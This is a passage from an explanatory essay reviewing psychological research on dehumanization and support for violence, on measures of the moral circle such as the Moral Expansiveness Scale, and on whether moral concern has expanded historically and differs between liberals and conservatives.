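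Vaes found that participants did associate human traits more strongly with Britons than with immigrants. The difference was 0.68 standard deviations (*d* = 0.68) for traits that set humans apart from animals and 0.28 for traits that set them apart from robots, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. His participants also saw immigrants more favourably than Britons, so dislike cannot easily explain the result. Some of the disagreement may arise because Enock's team recruited only right-wing participants for its studies of immigrants, and Vaes did not. However, the average correlations from which he calculated these effects were all below 0.1, and he did not ask whether participants were willing to harm immigrants.

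*Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) did examine harm. Its two preregistered studies, with 100 participants each, replicated an influential finding by Bastian and colleagues that people want harsher punishment for criminals to whom they attribute fewer human traits. Participants read about offenders such as Charlie, who smashed a pint glass in a pub and stabbed another customer with it. The less refined, rational, moral and civilized they thought the offenders were, the more harshly they wanted to punish them. These ratings accounted for 27% of the variation in recommended punishment for violent criminals and 15% for thieves.

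In two further studies, with 130 participants each, half the participants rated offenders on undesirable traits that are distinctively human, such as being corrupt, arrogant or bitter. Higher ratings on these traits went with harsher punishment, although they should have gone with milder punishment if denying people human traits leads to harsher treatment. For thieves, an extra 10 points on the undesirable traits went with a punishment 6.5 points harsher on a 100-point scale, while an extra 10 points on desirable human traits went with one about 4 points milder.

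Brennan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 136 participants read descriptions of four prisoners and said how much they agreed with granting each one parole.

| How the prisoner was described | Type of trait | Agreement with parole, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultured, civilized, sophisticated, moral | Desirable, uniquely human | 78.0 |
| Energetic, trusting, genuine, curious | Desirable, shared with animals | 77.6 |
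| Uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated, stupid | Undesirable, shared with animals | 49.8 |
| Corrupt, controlling, arrogant, bitter | Undesirable, uniquely human | 27.9 |

Participants were harshest on the prisoners with the bad traits that only humans have. A second experiment, also with 136 people, compared human traits with traits that robots share. Desirable traits again raised agreement with parole by about 40 points, and whether the traits were human made no significant difference.

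The parole comparison is imperfect because a corrupt and controlling prisoner sounds more likely to reoffend than an unrefined one. All six studies also concern punishment, in which people respond to what they think someone deserves. The studies are good evidence that a perceived lack of human traits is not why people punish criminals, but they provide little evidence about whether dehumanization helps people exploit or ignore others.

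### Support for violence

These criticisms apply less directly to blatant dehumanization, because open ratings and subtle measures can give different results for the same group. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* reports such a difference for criminals. The open ratings must therefore reflect something the subtle measures do not, and dislike is again the obvious candidate.

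In an early experiment on blatant dehumanization, Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) found that people were more aggressive towards a group described to them as a "rotten, animalistic bunch" than towards one described neutrally. But hearing that people are rotten presumably also makes one dislike them, as Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. The 1975 experiment did not separate the effect of dehumanization from that of dislike. Landry and colleagues tried to do so in a meta-analysis, a set of surveys and an experiment of their own.

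The meta-analysis covered 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Support for violence correlated with dehumanization at 0.35 and with dislike at 0.16. Dehumanization and dislike also correlated with each other at 0.40, so Landry and colleagues entered both into one model. In that model, a rise of one standard deviation in dehumanization went with a rise of 0.30 standard deviations in support for violence. The corresponding figure for dislike was 0.04, which was not distinguishable from zero.

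This comparison somewhat understated the link between dislike and support for violence, because 63% of the results for dislike came from general measures, such as how warm or cold participants felt towards a group. These correlated with support for violence at only 0.09. The correlation was 0.25 for intense emotions such as anger, and 0.33 for prejudiced attitudes, nearly as high as for dehumanization. The evidence was also geographically narrow, with 97% of the results coming from the United States, Britain and Germany.

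Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples, most of them from countries at war or with a recent history of religious violence. They measured dehumanization with the Ascent of Man slider and with statements such as that a group's members "don't seem truly human". They also measured contempt, anger, disgust and hatred toward the group, and how immoral and unintelligent participants thought it was. Participants then answered questions about extreme violence. Israelis and Palestinians, for instance, said whether their side should kill everyone on the other side, and Russians and Ukrainians said whether theirs should execute captured soldiers. The coefficients below are for dehumanization, after accounting for these negative emotions and judgments.

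| Who rated whom | Participants | Coefficient for support for violence | Share rating the group 70 or lower | Of those, share who meant it literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans on Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and pedophiles | 396 | 0.36 | 55% | 58% |
| Russians on Ukrainians | 548 | 0.25 | 15% | 42% |
| Ukrainians on Russians | 534 | 0.40 | 71% | 67% |
| Israelis on Palestinians, November 2023 | 900 | 0.31 | 38% | 54% |
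| Palestinians on Israelis, November 2023 | 426 | 0.35 | not asked | not asked |
| Indian Hindus on Muslims | 484 | 0.14 | 20% | 56% |
| Indian Muslims on Hindus | 485 | 0.25 | 13% | 56% |

Dehumanization predicted support for violence in every sample. It was a significantly stronger predictor than alternatives such as hatred or authoritarianism in 69% of comparisons, and it was never significantly weaker. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use the ratings only to express dislike.

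The last column comes from a follow-up question to people who had rated a group 70 or lower out of 100. They could say they had answered metaphorically, to express some other attitude towards people they considered fully human, or literally, because they believed the group was "in some sense" truly less than human. Of the 1,180 people who qualified, 59% said they had meant it literally, and they made up about a fifth of everyone in the six samples. At the same levels of dehumanization and dislike, they supported violence more strongly than those who had answered metaphorically, by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale.

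So dehumanizing ratings are often more than a figure of speech. But "in some sense" is vague, and people might accept the phrase because they think the group is morally worse. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, American participants who gave immigrants low ratings on the slider mostly explained their ratings by citing illegality and crime. These explanations are closer to condemnation than to a belief about what kind of creature an immigrant is.

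Correlations also don't show the direction of cause. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* discusses work by the sociologist Luft, who suggests that dehumanization sometimes follows violence instead of preceding it. Landry and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 753 Americans. They randomly assigned 341 to read a news article and watch videos in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about the invasion of Ukraine and described disobeying orders to advance. The other 412 were given nothing to read or watch. All the participants then rated Russian soldiers and said whether Ukraine should commit war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

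Participants who had seen the article and videos dehumanized Russian soldiers less (*d* = 0.48) and supported war crimes less (*d* = 0.40, or 0.59 points on a 7-point scale). They also disliked the soldiers less on every measure. Landry and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in support for war crimes was explained by the change in each attitude. The total effect was −0.33, and reduced dehumanization accounted for −0.24 of it, more than any form of dislike.

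The experiment shows that the material reduced support for war crimes. It is weaker evidence that the material did so by making the soldiers seem more human, because the researchers did not vary dehumanization separately from the other attitudes. Landry and colleagues acknowledge that a mediation analysis cannot establish which attitude changed first. The material may also have made the soldiers seem less immoral. It emphasized remorse, which is the kind of emotion that Over says makes people seem nicer, and a soldier who disobeyed orders has done less to deserve execution. However, changes in how immoral participants thought the soldiers were did not significantly explain the effect. All of these results are about what people say they support, not violence they commit.

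### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Over also argues that people often attack a group because they see its members as human. Only a human being can be a criminal or a traitor, and seeing people in these ways puts them in more danger. Lynch mobs in the American South presented their killings as justice for crimes, and Nazi propaganda portrayed Germans as the victims of Jewish plots.

The psychologist Paul Bloom, Manne, and Johannes Lang, who has written about the Nazi camps, argue that torturers humiliate people because people can feel shame and understand what is happening to them. People kill rats, but they do not make rats watch other rats die, or disgrace one in public as a warning to the rest. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues reply that nobody thinks dehumanization explains every kind of cruelty. But this is one of two criticisms by Over that they think have merit, because many theories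 assume without testing it that seeing a human mind in someone is enough to arouse moral concern.

Rai, Valdesolo and Graham tested a version of this idea in 2017. They distinguished instrumental violence, which people commit for gain, from moral violence, which people commit because they think the victim deserves it. They treated dehumanization as denying someone a mind, and found that it made people more willing to harm others for gain but not more willing to harm them as punishment. Over describes a part of this work in which participants who thought sweatshop workers less able to make plans, or to feel love and pain, were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour. She adds that thinking about a target's mental states made people more inclined to moral violence.

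The two kinds of harm correspond fairly well to zero and negative weight. A factory owner who gives his workers zero weight wants cheap shirts and gains nothing from the workers' exhaustion itself. Believing that they hardly feel it eases his conscience. Someone who wants revenge gives his enemy's suffering negative weight, and the revenge would not satisfy him if he believed the enemy could not suffer. He also holds his enemy to rules of right and wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to avenge. In the earlier formula, he may include the enemy fully in his concern for justice while giving negative coverage to the enemy's welfare. This also explains why Brennan and colleagues found that denying people human traits mattered so little in their study of punishment.

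Humiliation is harder to classify. An overseer who whips a slave in front of the others may only want to frighten them into working. He uses their fear and shame to do this, and might not otherwise care whether they suffer. Manne's examples therefore show that perpetrators know their victims have human minds, which is evidence against theories that say perpetrators overlook this. The examples do not show that perpetrators count the suffering as a gain. Cruelty that brings no other benefit would be better evidence of that.

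Landry and colleagues think this distinction explains part of the dispute, because critics of the hypothesis tend to focus on the denial of mind, while Landry and colleagues study people who openly deny that a group is human. They don't settle whether open dehumanization removes a restraint on harming a group or supplies a motive for it, by making the group seem depraved and threatening. Some of their evidence suggests a motive. In the meta-analysis, dehumanization was most strongly linked to support for violence when the target was a wartime enemy or had violated a moral norm. In the surveys, people who meant their ratings literally described the group as inherently depraved more often than those who meant them metaphorically, and used more words related to impurity, which looks more like hatred than indifference.

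The questions about violence could not show whether people supported it out of indifference to the victims or hatred of them. One question put to Russians and Ukrainians was whether their side should bomb major enemy cities even if this killed many civilians. Someone who gave those civilians no weight could agree simply because he thought it would help win the war. Executing captured soldiers, who are no longer much of a threat, makes more sense as punishment or revenge. Landry and colleagues combined such answers into a single score, which predicts support for violence well but does not separate the two motives.

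The difference matters for attempts to reduce violence. Over warns that encouraging people to think about an out-group's humanity could backfire if it draws attention to the group's supposed malice. Someone who has never thought about sweatshop workers may change his mind when he learns how much they suffer, but the same information could please someone who hates them. The material about the Russian soldiers emphasized their remorse more than their suffering, and remorse gives even a hostile reader some reason to want them punished less.

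## The moral circle and whether it has expanded

Ratings of how human a group seems indirectly measure how much moral weight people give it. Other researchers ask people directly how much moral concern they have for various beings. They use the idea of a *moral circle*, the boundary around the beings someone thinks deserve moral concern. Psychologists took the idea from historians and philosophers, most of whom believed the circle had grown over the centuries.

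### From Lecky to Singer

Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the second century, pictured a person's relationships as a set of circles, with the strongest duties towards those nearest the centre. He did not discuss whether the circles grow over time. Anthis and Paez trace the idea that they do to the historian William Lecky, who wrote in 1869. Lecky wanted to explain why people in different periods judged the same practices, such as gladiators killing each other for sport, so differently. He thought moral standards had varied greatly but had a "natural history" with a direction. In his account, people's kindness at first reached only their families, then their class and nation, and in time all of humanity and even animals.

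The philosopher Peter Singer made the image of the moral circle famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that altruism began as help for relatives and that reasoning then extended it to others, because people who reason about ethics can work out that, from an impartial point of view, their own interests matter no more than anyone else's.

Singer's circle has only an inside and an outside, which fits his view that equal interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. A being that counts at all therefore counts fully. A hen may have fewer interests than a person, but if both feel the same pain, it is equally bad. In the earlier formula, coverage would always be 0 or 1, and any other difference between the hen and the person would have to come from how well each fares.

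Psychologists wanted to describe how people actually think, and most people are not impartial even among those they care about. Early studies still borrowed the idea of a boundary with every being either inside or outside it. Simon Laham, for example, asked some participants to choose which beings to include in their moral circle and others to choose which to exclude. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reports that those who chose which to exclude ended up with larger circles. If people had a definite boundary in mind, both methods should have produced the same circle. Apparently, many beings fall in a middle region, and people leave them inside or outside the circle depending on where the task starts them.

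### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

In *Moral expansiveness* (2016), Crimston, Bain and colleagues replaced the single boundary with four levels of concern. Participants place 30 beings and things in a diagram of concentric circles. The inner circle (3 points) is for those that deserve the highest concern and whose treatment the participant feels personally responsible for. The outer circle (2 points) is for moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for minimal concern and no obligation. Anything outside the boundary gets 0, meaning that concern for it would be "extreme or nonsensical".

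The items fall into ten categories, with three items in each. Six categories are human: family and friends, the in-group, the out-group, revered people such as charity workers, stigmatized people such as refugees, and villains (a murderer, a terrorist and a child molester). The other four are highly sentient animals such as chimpanzees, less sentient ones such as bees, plants, and natural places such as the Grand Canyon. The points add up to a score from 0 to 90. The first 117 Americans surveyed averaged 44. In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) reported an average of 46 among 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries. They found that scores varied far more within countries than between them.

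In *Moral expansiveness short form*, Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues cut the list to one item from each category and gave it to about half of a sample of 518 Americans. Every answer had to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each item's average and standard deviation limit how many people can have put it outside the boundary. The last column gives those limits.

| Item | Average, from 0 to 3 | Share who can have put it outside |
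|---|---|---|
| Family member | 2.98 | under 1% |
| Person with an intellectual disability | 2.21 | at most 6% |
| Charity worker | 2.08 | at most 7% |
| American citizen | 2.05 | at most 7% |
| Someone with different religious beliefs | 1.72 | at most 17% |
| Dolphin | 1.48 | 4% to 27% |
| Old-growth forest | 1.41 | 5% to 28% |
| Fish | 1.28 | 13% to 34% |
| Apple tree | 1.08 | 22% to 37% |
| Murderer | 0.71 | 54% to 65% |

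Few of these Americans, then, put an ordinary human group wholly outside the moral circle, but more than half put a murderer there. The same kind of calculation for the 2016 sample implies that at most 15% excluded all three out-group members (a foreigner, a supporter of the opposing party and someone of a different religion), while at least a quarter excluded all three villains. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* found a similar order in China, where participants on average put out-groups and stigmatized people at the fringes of the circle and only evildoers outside it.

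A score of 0 for the murderer could mean either indifference or a wish that he suffer, because the scale has no negative scores. Crimston's team asked whether villains rank so low because people think they can't feel much or think they deserve punishment. The second seems much more likely, since hardly anyone doubts that murderers feel pain. If so, the most common exclusion of human beings on this scale is mainly a judgment about what they deserve.

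The scores for ordinary groups may also overstate how much people care about them. The out-group consists of foreigners and people with other beliefs, not enemies in a war, and respondents give up nothing by placing a stranger in the outer circle of a diagram. Most of them may have answered sincerely but never had to choose between a stranger's interests and their own.

### Sacrifice and volunteering

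Crimston's team therefore looked at whether people with higher scores would give up more for others. In one study, 289 Americans imagined a dictator who planned to wipe out various groups but would spare a group if someone volunteered to die in its place. Participants said how many members would have to be in danger before they would volunteer. The groups included people from their hometown, people from Africa, prisoners, chimpanzees and ants. Scores correlated at 0.25 with overall willingness to die, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. The scale explained about 2% of the variation beyond what 17 other measures, including empathy and religiosity, explained. In an earlier study, scores also correlated at 0.25 with willingness to donate a kidney to people such as refugees and convicted murderers.

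These sacrifices were hypothetical. The team's evidence on volunteering comes from 89 Australian psychology students, who could stay after a survey to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Students with higher scores were more likely to write, with the odds rising by an estimated 6% per point, although the data were also compatible with almost no effect. Writing a short message takes only a little effort, and helping a chimpanzee is weak evidence of how people treat human out-groups.

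*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 176 members of the general public, and found that the donors had wider moral circles. So did 119 effective altruists, people committed to doing as much good as they can with their resources. This is better evidence that answers on the scale reflect concerns people act on. However, the donors took the survey after donating, and donating may have led them to place strangers closer to the centre of their moral circles.

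People with a wide moral circle did not necessarily have weak ties to their own group. The donors scored lower than the general public on one measure of loyalty but higher on another. In the Chinese study, people who identified more with all of humanity cared more about those further out and no less about their families.

### What a score leaves out

A correlation of 0.25 is weak enough that many people's conduct may not match their stated concern. Someone can place cows in the outer circle of moral concern and still eat beef from a feedlot. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as much as humans do. They estimate that around 99% of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, yet only 5% to 6% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, a share that has barely changed since 1999.

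People can also include a being in their moral circle but be wrong about what is good for it. A farmer may care sincerely about his cows but believe that they hardly notice when he takes their calves away. A measure of whom people include would give him the same score as a farmer who knew better. Such mistakes can matter as much as exclusion. For example, officials have taken children from indigenous families in the belief that they were helping the children.

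Kirkland and colleagues add that a diagram with a centre may lead people to rank items against one another rather than judge each separately. A person who puts refugees at the fringes may think they deserve a good deal of moral concern, just less than her sister deserves.

The total score also treats the moral circle as something with a size. That would work well if everyone ranked beings in the same order and differed only in where they drew the boundary. In *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, Jaeger and Wilks (2023) tested how far judgments of moral concern depend on the person judging and how far on the being judged, using 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Australia. Both factors explained a substantial part of the variation, but the interaction between them explained as much as either did separately. So knowing how caring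 someone is in general, and how much people in general care about pigs, isn't enough to predict whether she cares about pigs.

In *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers*, Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos found that over a third of their 985 participants valued nature more than human out-groups. These "tree-huggers" had the same overall level of moral concern as the people who ranked out-groups above nature. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, which drew on surveys of more than 640,000 people as well as student samples, found that at least 25% reported valuing nature more than humans, and about 35% the reverse. A person can therefore have a high score while caring rather little about foreigners, and someone who starts to care about coral reefs may not care any more about refugees than before.

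### The case that the circle has widened

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that people have become much less violent over the centuries. As Kirkland and colleagues summarize this evidence, violent deaths fell fivefold when people moved from hunting and gathering to agriculture, and another 10- to 50-fold in Europe between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. They also describe early hunter-gatherers as caring only for their kin and tribe. Many countries have since abolished slavery and given women the vote. In 2008 Spain took steps towards granting great apes a right to life and freedom from torture, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand has the legal status of a person.

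Falling violence is only indirect evidence of wider concern. Pinker attributes some of the decline to strong states, which punish killers, and to commerce, which makes other people worth more alive than dead. Either could reduce killing without anyone's moral circle growing, much as Olmsted's tobacco planter protected his slaves from dangerous work because they were valuable. Changes in the law are better evidence when the people who campaigned for them had nothing to gain, as was true of most British opponents of the slave trade.

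Anthis and Paez point out that reformers who defended one excluded group often defended others. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill supported the abolition of slavery, equality for women and moral consideration for animals. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, also helped found the RSPCA. This suggests that including one group can make it easier to include the next. But Anthis and Paez acknowledge that something else, such as growing wealth, might have led to the inclusion of both, and we cannot infer much about most people from a few unusually sympathetic ones.

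### The case against

Some beings have dropped out of the moral circle. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now give less weight to the wishes of dead relatives and ancestors, and care less about supernatural beings and the natural environment. They also cite the political theorist John Rodman, who observed that some Roman philosophers included all animals when they discussed natural rights, while later philosophers limited justice to human beings.

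Whether these count as losses depends on who ought to be in the circle. An atheist will say that we stopped caring about spirits because there are none, so our beliefs improved and our concern did not shrink. Someone who thinks the dead have interests will see an injustice to billions of people. Anthis and Paez argue that wrongly excluding a group has been far more common in history than wrongly including one. That may be right, but people tend to use their own moral circle as the standard, so most of the ways earlier circles differed from it will look to them like superstitions or wrongful exclusions since corrected.

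The twentieth century is a more serious problem for the idea that the moral circle has grown steadily. Jews gained equal civil rights throughout the German Empire in 1871. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws took away their citizenship, and Nazi Germany went on to murder about six million European Jews. One could reply that many Germans had never really included Jews, so the law had widened but most people's concern had not. That would mean the Germans of the 1930s did not contract their circle, but also that the expansion in 1871 was smaller than it looked. Anthis and Paez think it unlikely that women, people of colour or children will lose their place in the moral circle, because the forces that Pinker describes will probably continue. A German in 1900 could have made much the same argument about Jews, citing decades of commerce and rising education.

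Farming is the largest piece of evidence against expansion. Anthis and Paez count over 100 billion domestic animals, mostly chickens and fish, compared with about 8 billion people. They describe crowded, filthy sheds and chickens that grow so fast that some collapse under their own weight. They conclude that the moral circle people report seems to be expanding to include animals in some societies, while the circle implied by their choices "has clearly narrowed".

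Factory farming may show how little chickens mattered all along, rather than that they came to matter less. Suppose people have always cared slightly about a chicken's comfort, enough to rule out pointless cruelty but not enough to justify paying much more for eggs. A farmer in 1800 could not have kept 50,000 birds indoors because he had no antibiotics or heated sheds. Once new methods made confinement cheap, the same slight concern would have allowed far more suffering. Under either explanation, the growth of stated concern did not prevent factory farming.

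### Gross and net expansion

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as expansion. Anthis and Paez say a community's moral circle has expanded since some earlier time if a number of beings who then got less than full moral consideration now get more, whether or not the change is an improvement. This is *gross* expansion, while *net* expansion subtracts any losses of consideration over the same period.

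Gross expansion of the moral circle, which counts additions without subtracting exclusions, is easy to establish. Nazi Germany could qualify, since it passed a strict animal protection law in 1933. Gross expansion therefore does not mean that people in general are safer from exclusion.

The claim that the moral circle has expanded overall is more interesting, but it requires a way to count gains and losses. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops giving moral consideration to one group of 1,000 individuals and starts giving it to two groups of 100. The circle has grown by one if we count groups, but shrunk by 800 if we count individuals. Neither count reflects how much consideration each being gained or lost, and there may be no neutral way to divide beings into groups.

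If we count only living humans, the moral circle has probably expanded overall in the past three centuries, though with terrible reversals. Far fewer laws exclude people by race or sex, and most people in surveys show at least some concern for foreigners. If we count every sentient animal equally, the answer depends almost entirely on farming, because farmed animals outnumber humans by more than ten to one. The circle has contracted if intensive farming reflects less concern for each animal than people used to have, but it may hardly have moved if people had just as little concern before and only the technology is new.

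Further expansion is not inevitable. Anthis and Paez think reversal is a smaller risk than stagnation, in which the circle keeps growing but never includes all sentient beings. They recommend efforts to widen it partly because the future could contain enormous numbers of beings that people find hard to care about, possibly including sentient computer programs.

### Scope and factual belief in the abolition of slavery

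Abolition is the standard example of a widening moral circle, and Anthis and Paez judge that moral campaigning did more than economics to end Britain's slave trade. But people can turn against slavery without widening their moral circle. A Londoner in 1780 might already have cared about anyone's suffering but not known what happened on slave ships, in which case accurate news would have been enough to change his mind. If he knew and thought that African suffering did not matter, more news would have made no difference, and his moral circle would have had to widen.

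British abolitionists seem to have tried to reach both people who didn't know how much enslaved people suffered and people who excluded them from moral concern. In 1788 they published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with hundreds of captives packed side by side, which mainly showed how much the captives suffered. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had already produced a medallion of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" It was an appeal to include the man in moral concern, and it gave no information about the conditions of slavery.

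Crimston's 2016 research found a fairly weak link between people's moral concern for others and how much they think others can feel. When 91 Americans rated how capable each of the 30 items was of feeling fear and pain, their average ratings correlated with their moral expansiveness at only 0.30. Those who attributed more feeling to others were no more willing to die for them. If the belief that slaves felt little pain had been the main obstacle to abolition, the link should be closer. The comparison with slavery is loose, because people today probably disagree more about the feelings of bees and trees than about those of other human beings. But the survey on farmed animals also suggests a weak link, since most Americans accept that the animals suffer and still buy the meat.

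People can also adopt a belief because it justifies an exclusion. Crimston's 2018 review cites research in which people were less likely to include animals in their moral circle when they were about to eat meat. Owning slaves may similarly have led a planter to believe that they felt little. If so, correcting that belief would have removed his excuse for excluding them but not his motive.

Some slaveholders went wrong in how they acted, rather than in what they believed or whom they said they cared about. Patrick Henry, for example, professed concern for his slaves but was unwilling to act on it.

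The way Britain ended slavery suggests that the scope of moral concern did change, though unevenly. The act of 1833 provided £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. It also made most of the freed people keep working for their former owners without pay for much of the week, an arrangement that lasted until 1838. Parliament freed them but did not apply to them the principle that victims of a wrong are owed compensation. Better information about their suffering cannot explain why they received freedom without compensation, since it would also have strengthened their claim to be paid. Slaveholders had allies in Parliament and the freed people had no votes there, so the terms also reflect what it took to pass the act.

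## Political and cultural differences in who counts

People today also disagree about who counts, partly along political lines. In the United States, liberals tend to speak up for foreigners, animals and the climate, and conservatives for family, community and nation. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, called these tendencies *universalism* and *parochialism*. They define universalism as greater moral regard for socially distant, loosely structured groups relative to close, tight-knit ones, and parochialism as the opposite. They do not intend "parochial" as a criticism. Because both definitions are comparative, a woman becomes more universalist if she starts caring more about strangers or if she stops caring about her brother, which has caused some confusion.

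### Seven studies of liberals and conservatives

Waytz and colleagues ran seven studies in which participants placed themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. A positive correlation in the table means that more conservative participants scored higher.

| Measure | Participants | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|
| Love for family | 3,364 | 0.065 |
| Love for friends | same study | −0.065 |
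| Love for all others | same study | −0.20 |
| Importance of national security | 13,156 | 0.46 |
| Importance of universal values, such as a world at peace | same study | −0.41 |
| Identification with one's community | 14,178 | 0.07 |
| Identification with one's country | same study | 0.28 |
| Identification with all humanity | same study | −0.34 |
| Liking for loosely moving dots over fixed shapes, two studies | 4,428 and 2,074 | −0.20 and −0.15 |
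| Share of 100 "moral units" given to humans | 131 | 0.32 |
| Share of unlimited "moral units" given to humans | 263 | 0.14 |

Liberals and conservatives differed clearly over the nation and the world, although someone can value national security without caring less about foreigners. They hardly differed over family and friends. A correlation of 0.065 accounts for about 0.4% of the variation, and Waytz and colleagues advised caution about it.

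The participants in the first five studies were visitors to a research website, and over 70% were liberals. But nationally representative American surveys from 1994 to 2014 showed a similar pattern. Results from Canada, Australia and Western Europe also resembled those from the United States, while results from Eastern Europe were more varied.

The researchers used animations of dots to try to show that the difference goes deeper than policy. Participants chose the animation they preferred from each pair, and conservatives tended to prefer dots that held a fixed shape. The researchers had designed this task to test a different idea and reinterpreted it later. They also estimated how much a preference for loose dots contributed to the link between ideology and a preference for wider social circles, and in the first of the two studies the contribution was close to zero. Someone's preference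 in dots would be a poor guide to whether they would help a refugee.

### The heatmap

The study with 131 participants has had by far the most public attention. The participants were Americans recruited online (64 liberals, 31 moderates and 36 conservatives). In one task, each of them divided 100 moral units among 16 categories drawn as concentric rings. The instructions compared these units to a currency for helping others and showing empathy. The nine inner rings covered humans, from immediate family through friends and acquaintances to people on all continents. The seven outer rings ran from mammals through other animals, alien life, plants and rocks to "all things in existence". The categories in this task did not overlap, so units given to extended family did not also go to immediate family.

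The more conservative participants were, the larger the share of units they gave to humans. Their answers about how people should ideally divide the units followed much the same pattern, so both sides apparently thought their own division was right. These results don't isolate concern for family, because the human share includes both a participant's mother and strangers on other continents. Waytz and colleagues also calculated a score that gave units more weight the further out their ring was. Conservatives scored lower, but moving units from foreigners to animals would be enough to raise a participant's score.

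In a separate task, participants clicked on the ring that marked how far their moral circle extended. According to Big Think's *The story behind the internet’s most viral (and misunderstood) political meme*, the instructions explained that choosing a ring meant including every ring inside it, so a participant who clicked on the ring for plants also included her family. The heatmap of these clicks shows that liberals' moral circles tended to extend further out than conservatives'. It doesn't show how much participants cared about the beings inside their circles.

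In early 2025, the heatmap spread on social media during arguments over the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Many people thought the bright patch on the liberals' map marked what liberals cared about most, and concluded that liberals cared more about rocks and aliens than about their own families. Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, reports that right-wing commentators and the Department of Homeland Security used the heatmap to make this kind of claim. The mistake was easy to make because the original paper's caption described the maps as indicating "highest moral allocation".

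### Whether wide concern comes at the family's expense

The task with 100 units is weaker evidence for the popular reading than it seems, because a fixed total makes wide concern look like weak concern for family. Suppose two people care about their families equally, at 10 out of 10, but one cares about foreigners at 2 and the other at 10. If they divide the 100 units in proportion, the first gives family 83 and the second gives family 50.

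Waytz and colleagues recognized the problem and let another 263 participants hand out as many units as they liked. The totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in their totals, but conservatives still gave a somewhat larger share to humans. Even without a limit on units, though, one share has to fall when another rises. In the example, the second person's family would get half of her units however many she handed out.

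Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about families directly in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. They used versions of the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which lets people give everyone the top rating. They analysed ratings from a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and 3,201 others recruited online, then surveyed 899 more in a preregistered study. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all gave their highest ratings to those closest to them. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives to many distant targets, but people who cared more about distant others did not care less about close ones.

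Very conservative participants in the representative sample were a partial exception. They rated family and out-groups about equally, because they gave their relatives slightly lower ratings than other participants did. Dolan reports that this result did not hold up in the preregistered study, and Kyle Fiore Law, who led the research, regards it only as a question for future work.

Free ratings are bad at detecting small differences at the top of the scale, because almost everyone gives family the maximum. They can still reveal larger differences or a reversed order of concern. In the earlier study of altruists, Law and colleagues found that effective altruists expressed less concern for friends and family than the general public did, while people who had donated an organ to a stranger did not. Some participants may also give high ratings to everything, which would make concern for near and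 distant others seem to rise together. This may partly explain why ratings of the inner and outer circles correlated at 0.38 among 301 Chinese participants in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*.

The preregistered study also had participants divide 100 points among the same kinds of targets. This time there was a trade-off, with liberals giving more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends. Every political group still put close relationships first. Law told Dolan that ideology often explained only 1% to 3% of the variance in concern for distant targets.

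The popular reading of the heatmap is wrong about the order in which liberals rank people, but a small difference does appear when they have to ration their concern. Free ratings are better for finding out whom people include, while budgets are better for predicting what happens when claims compete, as they often do in practice. For example, a mother who gives a tenth of her income to charity has less to leave her children, however much she loves them.

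### Boundaries that run the other way

Conservatives in the United States are much more likely than liberals to believe that a human fetus has a right to life, so liberals do not have the wider circle for every kind of being. Opponents of abortion often compare their cause to the abolition of slavery. Neither the 16 rings nor the Moral Expansiveness Scale has a category for the unborn. Liberals gave more points to future generations, but that is a different group, and people on either side of the abortion dispute can care about those who will live in 2100. If the questionnaires included embryos, the gap between liberals and conservatives would probably be smaller.

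People can support legal abortion without excluding the fetus from moral concern. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1971 that even if a fetus is a person with a right to life, that right does not always entitle it to use a woman's body. Other supporters of abortion think an early embryo has no interests because it cannot feel or want anything. In the earlier formula, they need not set its coverage for suffering to zero, since it has no suffering to cover. Their opponents usually reply that the loss of a future life matters whether or not the embryo can feel it. Each side can therefore think the other is wrong about the scope of moral concern, when part of the dispute is about which concerns apply to an embryo.

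Some other political disagreements may also be less about who counts than they seem. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that liberals and conservatives make different assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and more evenly spread. In experiments, changing these assumptions changed people's moral judgments. A conservative who gives less attention to the plight of a minority may do so because he thinks its members are no more at risk than anyone else, which is a factual belief that evidence could support or contradict.

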